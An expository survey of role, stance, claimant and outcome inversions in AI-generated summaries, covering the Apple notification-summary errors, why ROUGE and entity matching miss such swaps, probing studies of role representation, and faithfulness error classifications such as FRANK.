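# Detecting role and stance inversions in fluent generated text

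## What role and stance inversions are, and why fluent text hides them

When a language model writes a summary, report or answer from a document, the text can be grammatical, stay on topic and name only people and events from the document, yet still get wrong how they relate to each other. For example, it may describe the company that sued as the defendant, or an opponent of a plan as a supporter. An *inversion* is an error that keeps the people, things and topic of the *source* (the text that the model is supposed to report) but reverses a relation between them. Anyone who judges a text by how well it reads, without comparing its relations with the source, practises *fluency-based oversight* and has no way to notice an inversion. The problem is worst for a *non-expert overseer*, who must approve a text without specialist knowledge of its subject or training in checking it.

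Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, made a widely reported error of this general sort in December 2024. One of its features condenses several notifications from the same app into a single line. In the week that feature reached the UK, it condensed three BBC News app alerts into a line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, but he had not shot himself. The line's other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate. Because the line appeared under the BBC's name, it also credited the broadcaster with a report it had never published.

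Was this an inversion in the strict sense? The BBC's account does not give the wording of the original alert, so nobody can say from it exactly what the model did. The man accused of shooting someone else did end up as the victim, which is at least half of an exchange of roles. BBC News described a second error, from the previous month, that looks different: a notification reading "Netanyahu arrested", apparently drawn from a New York Times report that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. There the model turned an order into an event, and nobody changed places. (The BBC could not independently verify that screenshot.)

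The BBC complained in December. In January Apple promised to make the role of AI clearer, and after further criticism it switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps (BBC News, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). They came back in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that Apple said it had improved them, that users could turn them on or off by category, and that italics and a label now marked them as AI summaries. Users who turned them on saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). A month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reported that its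 writer could not recall a wrong summary since the feature's return, compared with about one a week before, though this is one person's experience rather than a measured error rate.

Even in December 2024, readers could easily check a summary by tapping it to open the original alerts, as 9to5Mac noted at the time, but people use summaries so that they don't have to open the originals.

### Four kinds of inversion

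An invented case with a complete source makes it easier to take these errors apart. Suppose the source reads:

> The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping over a spill. Norvik's engineer, Ana Reis, told the court that the Board had ignored her warning about a valve. The Board's inspector, Tom Hale, disputed this. The judge rejected the Board's claim and ordered it to pay Norvik's costs.

A *role inversion* swaps who acted and who was acted upon. A *claimant inversion* attributes a statement or opinion to the wrong person in the source, often the speaker's opponent. A *stance inversion* names the right person but reverses their position. An *outcome inversion* reverses a result, such as who won or whether a treatment helped.

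| Kind | In the source | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping. | Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board. |
| Claimant | Reis told the court that the Board had ignored her warning. | Hale told the court that the Board had ignored Reis's warning. |
| Stance | Hale disputed what Reis said. | Hale agreed with what Reis said. |
| Outcome | The judge rejected the Board's claim. | The judge upheld the Board's claim. |

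The kinds of inversion can overlap. A text that credits Reis's testimony to Hale also attributes to Hale a view he opposed. Separate names are still useful because fixing a claimant error means correcting the name, while fixing a stance error means correcting the verb.

All four inverted statements are good English. The role inversion reads naturally because the Board and Norvik are both organisations, and either could sue the other. If the source had said that the Board replaced a valve, the inverted version would be that a valve replaced the Board, and any reader would notice the error. Inversions are therefore hardest to notice when both parties could plausibly play either role, as with two companies, two politicians or two drugs in a trial.

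Internal consistency does not help much either. An example is the summary "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board over a spill. The judge rejected Norvik's claim and ordered it to pay the Board's costs." The summary is consistent, but the Board actually lost the case, and a reader who has only the summary cannot know that.

### Inventions and omissions

A text is *faithful* if it contains nothing that its source contradicts or fails to support. This technical use of the word comes from work on summarization, where *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an influential account of unfaithful text. It counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, except paraphrases and whatever a reader can infer from the document. It distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent material from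 the document and include inversions, from *extrinsic* ones, which add material from outside it.

One of their examples shows both kinds of error. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. In one model's summary, "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" was chosen as the candidate. Khan, the office and the contest all come from the article, but the summary gives Goldsmith's nomination to his rival. Another model's summary included a "Nigel Goldsmith", who does not appear in the article. Checking whether each name appears in the article would catch "Nigel" but miss the error about Khan.

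Faithfulness to the source is not the same as truth. The same article never mentions the year of the election, but one model correctly added 2016, a true detail that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues were willing to tolerate such additions when they are correct. That tolerance does not cover inversions, because they misreport what the source does contain.

In July 2026, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, recorded that the New York Times had printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The words were invented, whereas attributing Poilievre's actual words to a rival would have been a claimant inversion.

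Omissions are harder to distinguish from inversions. If a summary of the court case leaves out Hale, every remaining sentence is faithful, but the reader hears only one side. If it leaves out the words "Reis told the court that", it presents her contested testimony that the Board had ignored a warning as fact, although it doesn't attribute the claim to the wrong person. Published classifications draw the line between omission and inversion differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the omission of crucial details under the same heading as an inverted outcome, a summary saying that US regulators rejected an Ebola vaccine they had approved.

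### Why counting words and matching names fails

The automatic checks that take the least compute compare surface wording. ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, counts the units two texts share. The units are single words in ROUGE-1 and pairs of neighbouring words in ROUGE-2. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual form of the score, F1, is twice the number of shared units divided by the total number of units in the two texts, so identical texts score 1. Name matching, or *entity overlap*, is simpler. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) defines it as the proportion of entities in the summary that are present in the source.

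The table shows these scores for the Harbour Board case. The first two rows use "The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping over a spill" as the comparison text, and the last two use "The judge rejected the Board's claim".

| Generated sentence | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Names found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board over a spill. | No | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | all |
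| Norvik Shipping was sued by the Harbour Board over a spill. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | all |
| The judge upheld the Board's claim. | No | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 | all |
| The judge dismissed the Board's claim. | Yes | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 | all |

The role inversion uses the same nine words as the source sentence, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. Its ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores are lower because the word order has changed. The true passive sentence also changes the order and adds two words, and the false sentence scores higher than the true one on all three measures. In the outcome rows, "upheld" and "dismissed" both fail to match "rejected" and lower the scores by the same amount. No cut-off on any of these scores would pass the faithful sentences and exclude the inverted ones.

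The four sentences were chosen to make a point, so they are weak evidence about averages, but larger tests show a similar tendency. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) took 500 pairs of source and summary from each of three collections, inserted one to three errors into correct summaries and measured how the scores changed. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, errors that left the names unchanged raised ROUGE-1 from 10.61 (out of 100) with no errors to 10.92 with three. BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning instead of spelling, fell from 83.76 to 83.26, while a random summary of a different article scored 80.08.

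Gabriel and colleagues rated BERTScore and ROUGE-2 as fairly sensitive to error, which is defensible for averages over hundreds of summaries. But a half-point shift doesn't help someone deciding whether to approve a single summary, because an accurate rephrasing can move the score as much. The same researchers observed that swapping "increased" for "decreased" in a sentence about Scotland's renewable energy leaves ROUGE-L unchanged. Measured against the correct sentence, the score would fall slightly because about one word in twenty no longer matches, but that is a small drop for a reversed meaning.

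Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, traced the fault to these counts giving every word equal weight, even though a single "not" can reverse a sentence. They also measured how well the scores correlated with human judgments of factual consistency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the correlation was 0.18 for ROUGE-2 and 0.28 for BERTScore; on XSum, it was 0.09 and 0.03. Those judgments cover factual errors of every kind, so they do not isolate inversions, which should be among the hardest errors to detect by counting words.

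Matching names does not help detect an inversion, which keeps the names by definition. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a summary may preserve every entity and still assign the roles wrongly, so a checker has to compare relations.

### Ways of comparing relations

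*Semantic role labeling* automatically marks who did each verb's action, to whom, when and where. In both the source sentence and the true passive version, it labels the Board as the one who sues and Norvik as the target. In the inverted sentence the two labels are swapped, which a program can detect. Katwe and colleagues use a simpler, related method that reduces each text to triples of subject, verb and object. Their program skips reporting verbs, which they regard as adding no factual content. If the skipped verbs include "tell", the triples for the Harbour Board case contain the ignored warning but not the person who testified to it, so the program misses a claimant inversion.

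Role labels on "it" or "her" are of little use until someone works out who or what the pronoun refers to. *Coreference* is the link between different expressions, such as a name and a pronoun, that refer to the same person or thing. In the court case, "her" is Reis, "it" is the Board, and "this", which Hale disputed, is a whole statement from the previous sentence. Such links run across sentences, which is one reason *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) recommends checking each summary sentence against the entire document. Summarizers also resolve references that they should leave open. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model behind Apple's summaries on 70,000 scenarios with an ambiguous pronoun, and in 77% of the summaries the model tied the pronoun to a specific profession. These errors are not inversions, because the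 source never established who the pronoun referred to. When the source does establish this, the same kind of guess can attribute a statement or action to the wrong person.

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The source entails that Norvik was a defendant, contradicts the statement that the judge upheld the Board's claim, and leaves open whether the spill killed any fish. The role inversion, "Norvik sued the Board," is harder to classify. Norvik could have sued the Board back, so strictly speaking, the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Most readers would call it a contradiction because they assume both sentences are about the same lawsuit. The sentence is unfaithful either way, but a checker that flags only contradictions might miss it. Even so, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgments of faithfulness better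 than ROUGE or BERTScore did.

A *model judge* is a language model prompted to decide whether a text is faithful to its source. It receives both texts and returns a verdict, often with reasons. One prompt can cover all four kinds of inversion, without a parser or a list of verbs. But the reasons are also generated text, so they can contain inversions too, such as reversing who sued whom.

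## Why models swap roles while the prose stays fluent

A language model gets most of its training from predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position, called the *loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of that token's probability, so it is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. This procedure does not separately mark who did what to whom.

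Getting roles right lowers the loss, but only in a few places. Suppose a model is predicting a report of the Harbour Board case and reaches the name of the party that sued. Early in training it gives the correct answer, the Board, a probability of 0.6, and later 0.95 (both figures are invented). The loss at that point falls by 0.46, from 0.51 to 0.05. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) reports a perplexity of 24.0 on Wikipedia articles for a small model of the GPT-2 type. That is an average loss of about 3.18 per token, or 318 over a paragraph of 100 tokens, so naming the right plaintiff would lower the total by only about 0.14%. Grammar and topic affect nearly every token, so getting them wrong raises the loss throughout the paragraph.

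A model can also predict ordinary text well without using grammar to work out roles, because general knowledge often makes it clear who did what. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) raises this as a problem with earlier tests, which took their sentences from natural text and so probably contained few hard cases. Only a sentence that still makes sense with the roles swapped, like the one about the Board suing Norvik, forces a model to rely on the grammar.

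These points explain why the pressure to learn roles is weak, but they don't show that models fail to learn them. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland go further and claim that next-token training can produce fluent text without any consistent picture of the people and events behind it. They cite the *reversal curse*, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". They also built a model that condenses each sentence into a list of numbers and uses those lists to predict later sentences. On a test of father–son relations, it learned to handle the reversed direction substantially faster than a comparable GPT-2. This is evidence that a model's design affects how well it handles the direction of a relation, at least at a very small scale. Their claim remains a conjecture as an explanation of why today's large models swap roles. The reversal curse also concerns facts learned in training,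 whereas a summarizer is given the facts in its input.

### Role information inside a model

Denning and colleagues looked for roles in the internal activity of models trained on word prediction alone. They started from 94 sentences in which either person could plausibly play either part, and wrote four variants of each. For "The lawyer saved the author" the variants were:

| Variant | Roles | Grammar | Words |
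|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | same | active | near-synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | passive | same |
| The author saved the lawyer. | swapped | active | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | swapped | passive | near-synonyms |

The researchers ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. Each layer of a model represents a sentence as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the researchers measured how close each variant's list was to the original's. In all four models, the false version, "The author saved the lawyer", was closer to the original than the true one, "The author was saved by the lawyer". ROUGE ranked the Norvik sentences in the same order. The effect was most consistent in BERT, where the researchers estimated that 95% to 100% of such sentence sets would show it, and least consistent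 in Llama 2, at 77% to 91%.

People did the opposite. On a similarity scale from 1 to 100, 117 participants rated the true passive well above the swapped sentence. They rated the swapped sentence no closer to the original than the last variant in the table, which changes the words, the grammar and the roles.

The models may still have kept track of the roles. A model needs word order and grammatical form to predict the next token, so those may dominate the overall similarity while a small part of the activity carries role information. A second experiment tested for such a part by training a simple classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. It used 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 grammatical structures. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and most layers of most models gave less than 0.6. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged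 between 0.59 and 0.67, but its accuracy fell as low as 0.32 on some structures not seen in training.

The *attention heads*, which set how much each word's representation draws on each of the other words, gave a different result. Using the weights from one head in BERT, the classifier reached 0.79. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the giver than to the recipient in most of the structures, wherever the two stood in the sentence. As a rough human comparison, 70.3% of participants rated same-role pairs as more similar than swapped ones. So at least one of these models could extract roles, though this information had little influence on the hidden activity that the researchers took as the sentence's overall representation. They examined attention heads only in BERT because their method needs a model that reads in both directions.

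The models tested were small or old. BERT and GPT-2 Small each had a little over 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Llama 2 had 7 billion and Persimmon had 8 billion. None had gone through the later training on human feedback that turns a word predictor into an assistant, and Denning and colleagues acknowledge that such training may change how a model handles roles. They also did not have the models generate text, so the experiment does not show how often a model with weak role representations produces a swapped sentence.

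A more recent example suggests the opposite. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) gave a model four sentences in which a doctor treats a lawyer or a lawyer treats a doctor, each in the active and the passive voice. It then measured from the model's internal activity how strongly the model favoured "doctor" over "lawyer" as the one who acts. The measure is the logarithm of the probability of "doctor" divided by the probability of "lawyer", so a positive value favours the doctor.

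| Sentence | Who treats | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | doctor | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | doctor | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | lawyer | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | lawyer | −2.38 |

The scores all have the right sign and change little with the order of the names, but their sizes are very unequal. If the logarithms are natural, the first score means "doctor" is about 6,300 times as likely as "lawyer", while the third means "lawyer" is less than three times as likely as "doctor". *A Bag of Concepts?* treats this imbalance as a baseline to subtract. The imbalance may arise because doctors treat people and lawyers mostly don't, so grammar and general knowledge favor different answers when the doctor is the patient. One set of four sentences isn't enough to establish that.

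### Whether a model's own probabilities expose a swap

A model that gives a faithful sentence a higher probability than a swapped one could in principle check its own work. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022), before models were good enough to act as judges when prompted. They used 23 models with 1 billion to 176 billion parameters. Each test item had a news article, a faithful summary and an unfaithful one. A model was right if it scored the faithful summary higher, so guessing would earn 50%.

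The researchers compared several ways of scoring. The simplest is the *log-likelihood*, log P(summary | article), which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the summary after reading the article. Its weakness is that a smooth, predictable sentence scores well whatever the article says. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for that by subtracting the score that the same summary gets without the article:

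PMI = log P(summary | article) − log P(summary)

The remainder is how much more likely the article makes the summary. The table shows the percentage of items that BLOOM, the largest model tested, got right on BBC articles. A program made the unfaithful summaries in the first three rows by editing correct ones, while those in the last row are real errors by summarization models.

| How the unfaithful summary arose | Log-likelihood | PMI |
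|---|---|---|
| A program replaced a name with another from the article | 97.1 | 69.5 |
| A program replaced a pronoun | 100.0 | 66.5 |
| A program negated a verb | 99.8 | 79.9 |
| A summarization model made a mistake | 48.6 | 59.3 |

The high accuracy on swapped names in the first column may overstate how well the models detect false statements. Tam and colleagues suspected that the program's edits often produced clumsy sentences, which get a low probability whether or not they are true. The second column supports them, since accuracy on replaced names falls by 28 points once the score discounts how natural the summary is by itself. The last row is also consistent with this explanation, because summarization models write fluent errors, and log-likelihood did no better than chance on them. The best variant, PMI averaged over the length of the summary, reached 72.4% on those errors.

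Replacing one name with another isn't quite a role inversion either, because the replaced name may not reappear. A true exchange, such as "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board", keeps both names and reads as well as the original, so it should be closer to the last row than to the first. This is an inference, because the test had no separate category for exchanged roles.

This check also works less well when a model applies it to its own text. When Tam and colleagues had seven summarization models score one another's unfaithful summaries, the models did worst on their own. This is expected, because each model had written its summary by choosing the most probable token at every step. If a model swapped two parties, it had probably assigned the swap a higher probability than the correct version.

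### The pull of the plausible

A model may also swap roles because it drifts from what a sentence states towards what usually happens. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested for this with sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", where the grammar is clear but the event is absurd. If asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail, a reader who follows the grammar answers no, while one who follows common sense answers yes.

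Each of seven models answered such questions under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the sentence, which joined the tested clause to two others. In the second, pieces of sums alternated with the words ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender"), and the model was told to ignore them. In the third, it had to solve the sums as well as answer the question. The researchers excluded grammatical constructions that a model could not handle reliably in the first condition, as well as trials where it got the sum wrong. A fall in accuracy on the absurd sentences therefore suggests that the extra load disrupted an ability the model otherwise had.

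GPT-4o showed the drift most clearly. On four of the six constructions, it was less accurate on implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums than in either of the other conditions. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally lost accuracy as soon as the sums appeared, and solving them made no clear further difference, so the presence of the sums alone may have caused the drop. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini also lost measurable accuracy on four constructions but stayed near 100% throughout. Emura and Sugawara did not test whether working through intermediate steps before answering kept these models' accuracy high, and they could not explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved differently.

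A small sample of people showed a similar pattern. The researchers recruited 33 native English speakers and kept data from the 14 who passed the same kind of screening as the models.

| Human accuracy | Sentence only | Sums present but ignored | Sums solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible sentences | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The gap between the rows grows from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, in line with older studies of how people misread implausible sentences. Emura and Sugawara ran no significance tests on these figures because they had so few participants.

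Under load, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini erred most often on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o also failed often on passives. Deleting the small grammatical words from these sentences leaves an ordinary event in an ordinary order, such as "chef, send, friend, gift" or "bartender, blend, cocktail". Emura and Sugawara infer that under load the models relied on the order of the content words and on general knowledge. Entailment models can take similar word-order shortcuts.

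This mechanism can only turn a strange statement into an ordinary one. It might lead a model to report that a doctor found a patient's tumour when the source said that the patient found the doctor's. It cannot explain why a model would swap the Harbour Board and Norvik Shipping, since both versions are equally ordinary. Still, unusual events are more likely to make the news, so these errors may affect the facts that a summary most needs to report. This experiment did not test summarizing, so it leaves open whether summarizing a long document burdens a model in the way that the sums did.

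### Sources that contradict what the model has learned

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence, in a large-scale test, that models make more errors when a source contradicts their stored knowledge. More errors would be expected if plausibility influenced how a model reads a source, because the model would "correct" the source to match what it had stored.

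The sources were short lists of subject-relation-object facts drawn from Czech and Slovak local knowledge. Each list also had a counterfactual version, with people, places or dates replaced at random by others of the same type, and a fictional version with invented names. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) turned the lists into one or two sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Each model also classified every list as factual, counterfactual or fictional, which showed how it had interpreted the input. A model judge, Kimi K3, scored the 102,492 outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

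On matched inputs, counterfactual lists scored an average of 0.049 lower than factual ones (4.44 versus 4.49), about one percent of the scale. Adding an instruction to treat every fact as authoritative, however implausible, hardly changed the scores.

The suspected corrections did occur, but too rarely to move the averages much. Given a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Both examples concern dates rather than roles.

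Reversed relations were a separate category. In one list, Ferdinand d'Este had voiced a character called Rákosníček, but the small model Gemma 4 E2B wrote "Ferdinand d'Este voiced by Rákosníček". The table gives the percentage of outputs with such a reversal, grouped by how the generating model had classified the list. The two figures in each cell come from two judges, Kimi K3 first and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview second.

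| Generating models | Classified as factual | Classified as fictional | Classified as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 1.8 |
| Medium | 1.3 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 3.1 | 1.3 / 2.7 |
| Small | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.6 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 4.1 |

By Kimi's labels, a model's size matters much more than whether it took the source to be false. Large models reversed a relation in 4 to 8 outputs per thousand, and small models in 26 to 29. The small models did no worse on lists they had classified as counterfactual than on lists they had classified as factual. The large models' rate doubled on lists they had classified as counterfactual, but from a very low base. By DeepSeek's labels it tripled, which on its own would look like decent evidence that models reverse what they take to be false.

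The overall scores also depend on the judge. DeepSeek put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, more than three times Kimi's figure for the same outputs. Kochelka and colleagues had reason to trust Kimi more. They scored 108 outputs by hand and did not use them to tune the judges' instructions. Kimi matched the human score on 71.3% of these outputs and DeepSeek on 48.1%, even though they had used DeepSeek to tune the instructions. They warn that the judges' error labels are less stable than the scores, so the percentages in the table are best treated as approximate.

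Even the small penalty in Kimi's scores may come from how Kimi grades rather than from the models that wrote the text. Compared with human scorers, Kimi was too generous by 0.35 points on factual inputs but by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. That 0.19-point gap is nearly four times the penalty. One can't simply subtract it, because the hand-scored sample was chosen to include many poor outputs, but it leaves little support for the original idea for these models and this task.

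Unlike summarization, this task gives the model lists that state each relation explicitly, with nothing to leave out. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off. The rate of 0.4% to 0.8% therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often a current model inverts a relation when it condenses a long report.

### Cutting and merging sentences

Condensing a text means deleting some words and combining the rest, and either step can change who did what. For example, deleting "was" and "by" from "Norvik Shipping was sued by the Harbour Board" leaves "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board", which is grammatical but false.

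Deleting whole sentences can have the same effect, even when the summary copies the rest word for word. Tam and colleagues give two examples from programs that summarize by selecting sentences. In one article, a passenger called Oliver Minatel said a stranger had tried to choke him on a flight. The summary began with Minatel asleep in his seat and continued with "the man kept trying to get out of his seat". In the article "the man" was the attacker, but in the summary he appears to be Minatel, the victim. The other article reported that a Californian regulator had fined the utility Pacific Gas & Electric $1.6 billion. The summary placed a statement by the regulator directly before a quotation from the company's chief executive, without naming him. This claimant inversion makes the regulator seem to be the "we" who had "worked hard to do the right thing".

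The probability test also failed on copied text of this kind. When the unfaithful summary was copied word for word from the article, BLOOM gave the faithful, human-written summary the higher score less than 10% of the time. It also favoured copied summaries that were faithful, so the copying itself raised the score.

A summarizer can go wrong in more ways when it merges sentences. To merge Ana Reis's testimony with the sentence in which Tom Hale disputes it, the summarizer has to choose a subject, a verb and a claim from the two sentences, and keep track of who said what. If it takes Hale from the second sentence and "told the court" from the first, the result is "The Board's inspector, Tom Hale, told the court that the Board had ignored a warning about a valve". Every phrase has a basis in the source. The only error is that Reis's claim is now attributed to Hale, and nothing in the wording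 shows that two sentences were merged.

Experiments on merging confirm part of this account. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues had people judge sentences that five summarizers had made by combining sentences from an article. Most were grammatical, but they were often unfaithful to the article. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that the summarizers of the time had difficulty merging even two sentences, and argued that a system must recognise what links the sentences, such as two expressions for the same person. To count as a merger in that study, an output needed at least two content words from each source sentence that did not appear in the other. The false sentence about Hale would meet this criterion, which tests where the words come from but not how they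 fit together.

The early summarizers also merged sentences much less than people do. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) reports that merging produced 6% of the sentences in one well-known system's summaries and 32% of those in summaries by people. A summarizer that merges more often, as people do, will therefore face this risk more often. In the test data of *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024), each summary sentence combined an average of 2.7 statements from the source documents. Some of these repeated one another, leaving about 1.6 distinct groups of statements per sentence.

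None of these studies separates role swaps from other errors. They show that merged sentences are often unfaithful, but the claim that merging causes inversions rests on worked examples like the one about Hale. A more recent experiment by Kochelka and colleagues tests this indirectly by asking models to fit between one and nine facts into a sentence or two. Kimi's average faithfulness score fell from 4.53 for a single fact to 4.36 for four or more. But the same score also penalises omissions, and longer lists give a model more chances to leave something out. The best of the nine models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 4.95 on single facts and 4.96 on the longest lists, although DeepSeek's scores for the same outputs fell from 4.95 to 4.66.

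## Deciding what counts as an inversion: the error classifications

Counting inversions, or measuring how many a checker finds, requires a labelling scheme, which is a list of error classes with rules for deciding where a faulty sentence belongs. Researchers have published many such schemes, but designed most of them for summarization errors in general, and inversions are scattered across the classes.

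### The FRANK classes

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, defined seven classes of error and used them to label the FRANK dataset. They began with *frame semantics*, a linguistic theory that treats a statement as a predicate, usually a verb, and its participants. Some participants are essential to the meaning, such as the two sides in a lawsuit, while others, such as the date, add detail. Predicate errors concern the predicate, entity errors the essential participants, and circumstance errors the added detail. Coreference and discourse link errors concern the connections between statements, and the remaining two classes cover statements that a reader can't check against the source.

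The examples below come from the Harbour Board case. The last column gives the percentage of faulty summaries in FRANK that contained each class of error.

| Class | What is wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | The judge upheld the Board's claim. | 10% |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The judge sued Norvik Shipping. | 36% |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner, direction or modality (whether something did, may or must happen) | The judge may order the Board to pay Norvik's costs. | 13% |
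| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing | "Tom Hale disputed this", as a summary's opening sentence | 10% |
| Discourse link | The order of events, or what caused what | The Board sued after the judge rejected its claim. | 3% |
| Out of article | Content that the source does not contain | The spill killed thousands of fish. | 27% |
| Grammar | The sentence makes no sense | The Board costs sued have ordered. | 12% |

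The percentages add up to more than 100 because one summary can contain several errors. About 1% of faulty summaries had an error that fitted none of the classes.

The dataset covers 250 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, each summarized by five systems, and 250 from XSum, each summarized by four. Three crowd workers judged each sentence of the 2,250 summaries. They decided whether the sentence was factual and, if it was not, chose one or more error classes. Workers had to score above 85% on a qualification test. The researchers also planted sentences with known errors and blocked anyone who caught fewer than half of them.

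The workers agreed moderately well on whether a sentence was factual, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less well on the class of error, with a kappa of 0.39, even though that figure covers only the sentences that all three workers had rejected. Their majority labels closely matched one expert's (a kappa of 0.86), but on only 20 summaries.

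When two workers chose the same class and the third did not, the third often saw no error. This was true of 70% of the dissenting labels on coreference errors. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute this to readers filling in a missing referent from the article without noticing. Workers also tended to confuse predicate errors with out-of-article errors, because they disagreed about whether the article let them verify a relation. Reversed verdicts could easily cause the same confusion. The word "upheld" appears nowhere in the Harbour Board source, so one worker may see a reversed result where another sees outside information.

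The systems date from about 2015 to 2020 and made far more errors than current models do. At least one sentence was wrong in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The mix of errors varied even among these systems. Entity errors were the most common class overall, but faulty summaries by BART, one of the stronger systems, had more coreference errors (33%) than entity errors (25%). The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to the errors current models make.

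### Where inversions end up

Pagnoni and colleagues explicitly place role swaps under entity error, but that class also includes every other kind of wrong participant. Their example is a substitution rather than a swap, a summary that names a COVID-19 vaccine where the article has an Ebola vaccine.

Their example of a predicate error is an outcome inversion, in which the Ebola vaccine is rejected instead of approved. A stance inversion such as "Hale agreed with what Reis said" would also be a predicate error. But "The judge ordered Norvik to pay the Board's costs" is an entity error, because it reverses the outcome of the case by exchanging two names.

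The label for a wrong claimant depends on the grammar of the sentence, because there is no separate class for this error. In "Hale told the court that the Board had ignored Reis's warning", the subject of "told" is wrong, so this is an entity error. If the summary has just mentioned Hale and continues "He told the court", it is a coreference error. If the summary says "according to Hale", a worker could reasonably label it a circumstance error.

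A case in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization* (2023) comes close to a real claimant inversion. Katy Bourne, the police and crime commissioner for Sussex, had asked for a study of bringing two fire services under her authority. West Sussex County Council replied that it already had an excellent model. A summarizer attributed her wish to "West Sussex's police and crime commissioner", which combines her title with the council's name. The official label for this error is "intrinsic noun phrase error". The same label is given to a made-up summary that says a boy is on FaceTime with his mother when he is actually talking to his father.

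The word "swap" is also confusing, because researchers use it for both an exchange and a replacement. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) reuses the FRANK classes and explains that entity errors typically occur when a summary "swaps entities". *InFi-Check* (2026) uses similar classes to construct errors deliberately, and its example of swapping entities replaces one show's title with another's.

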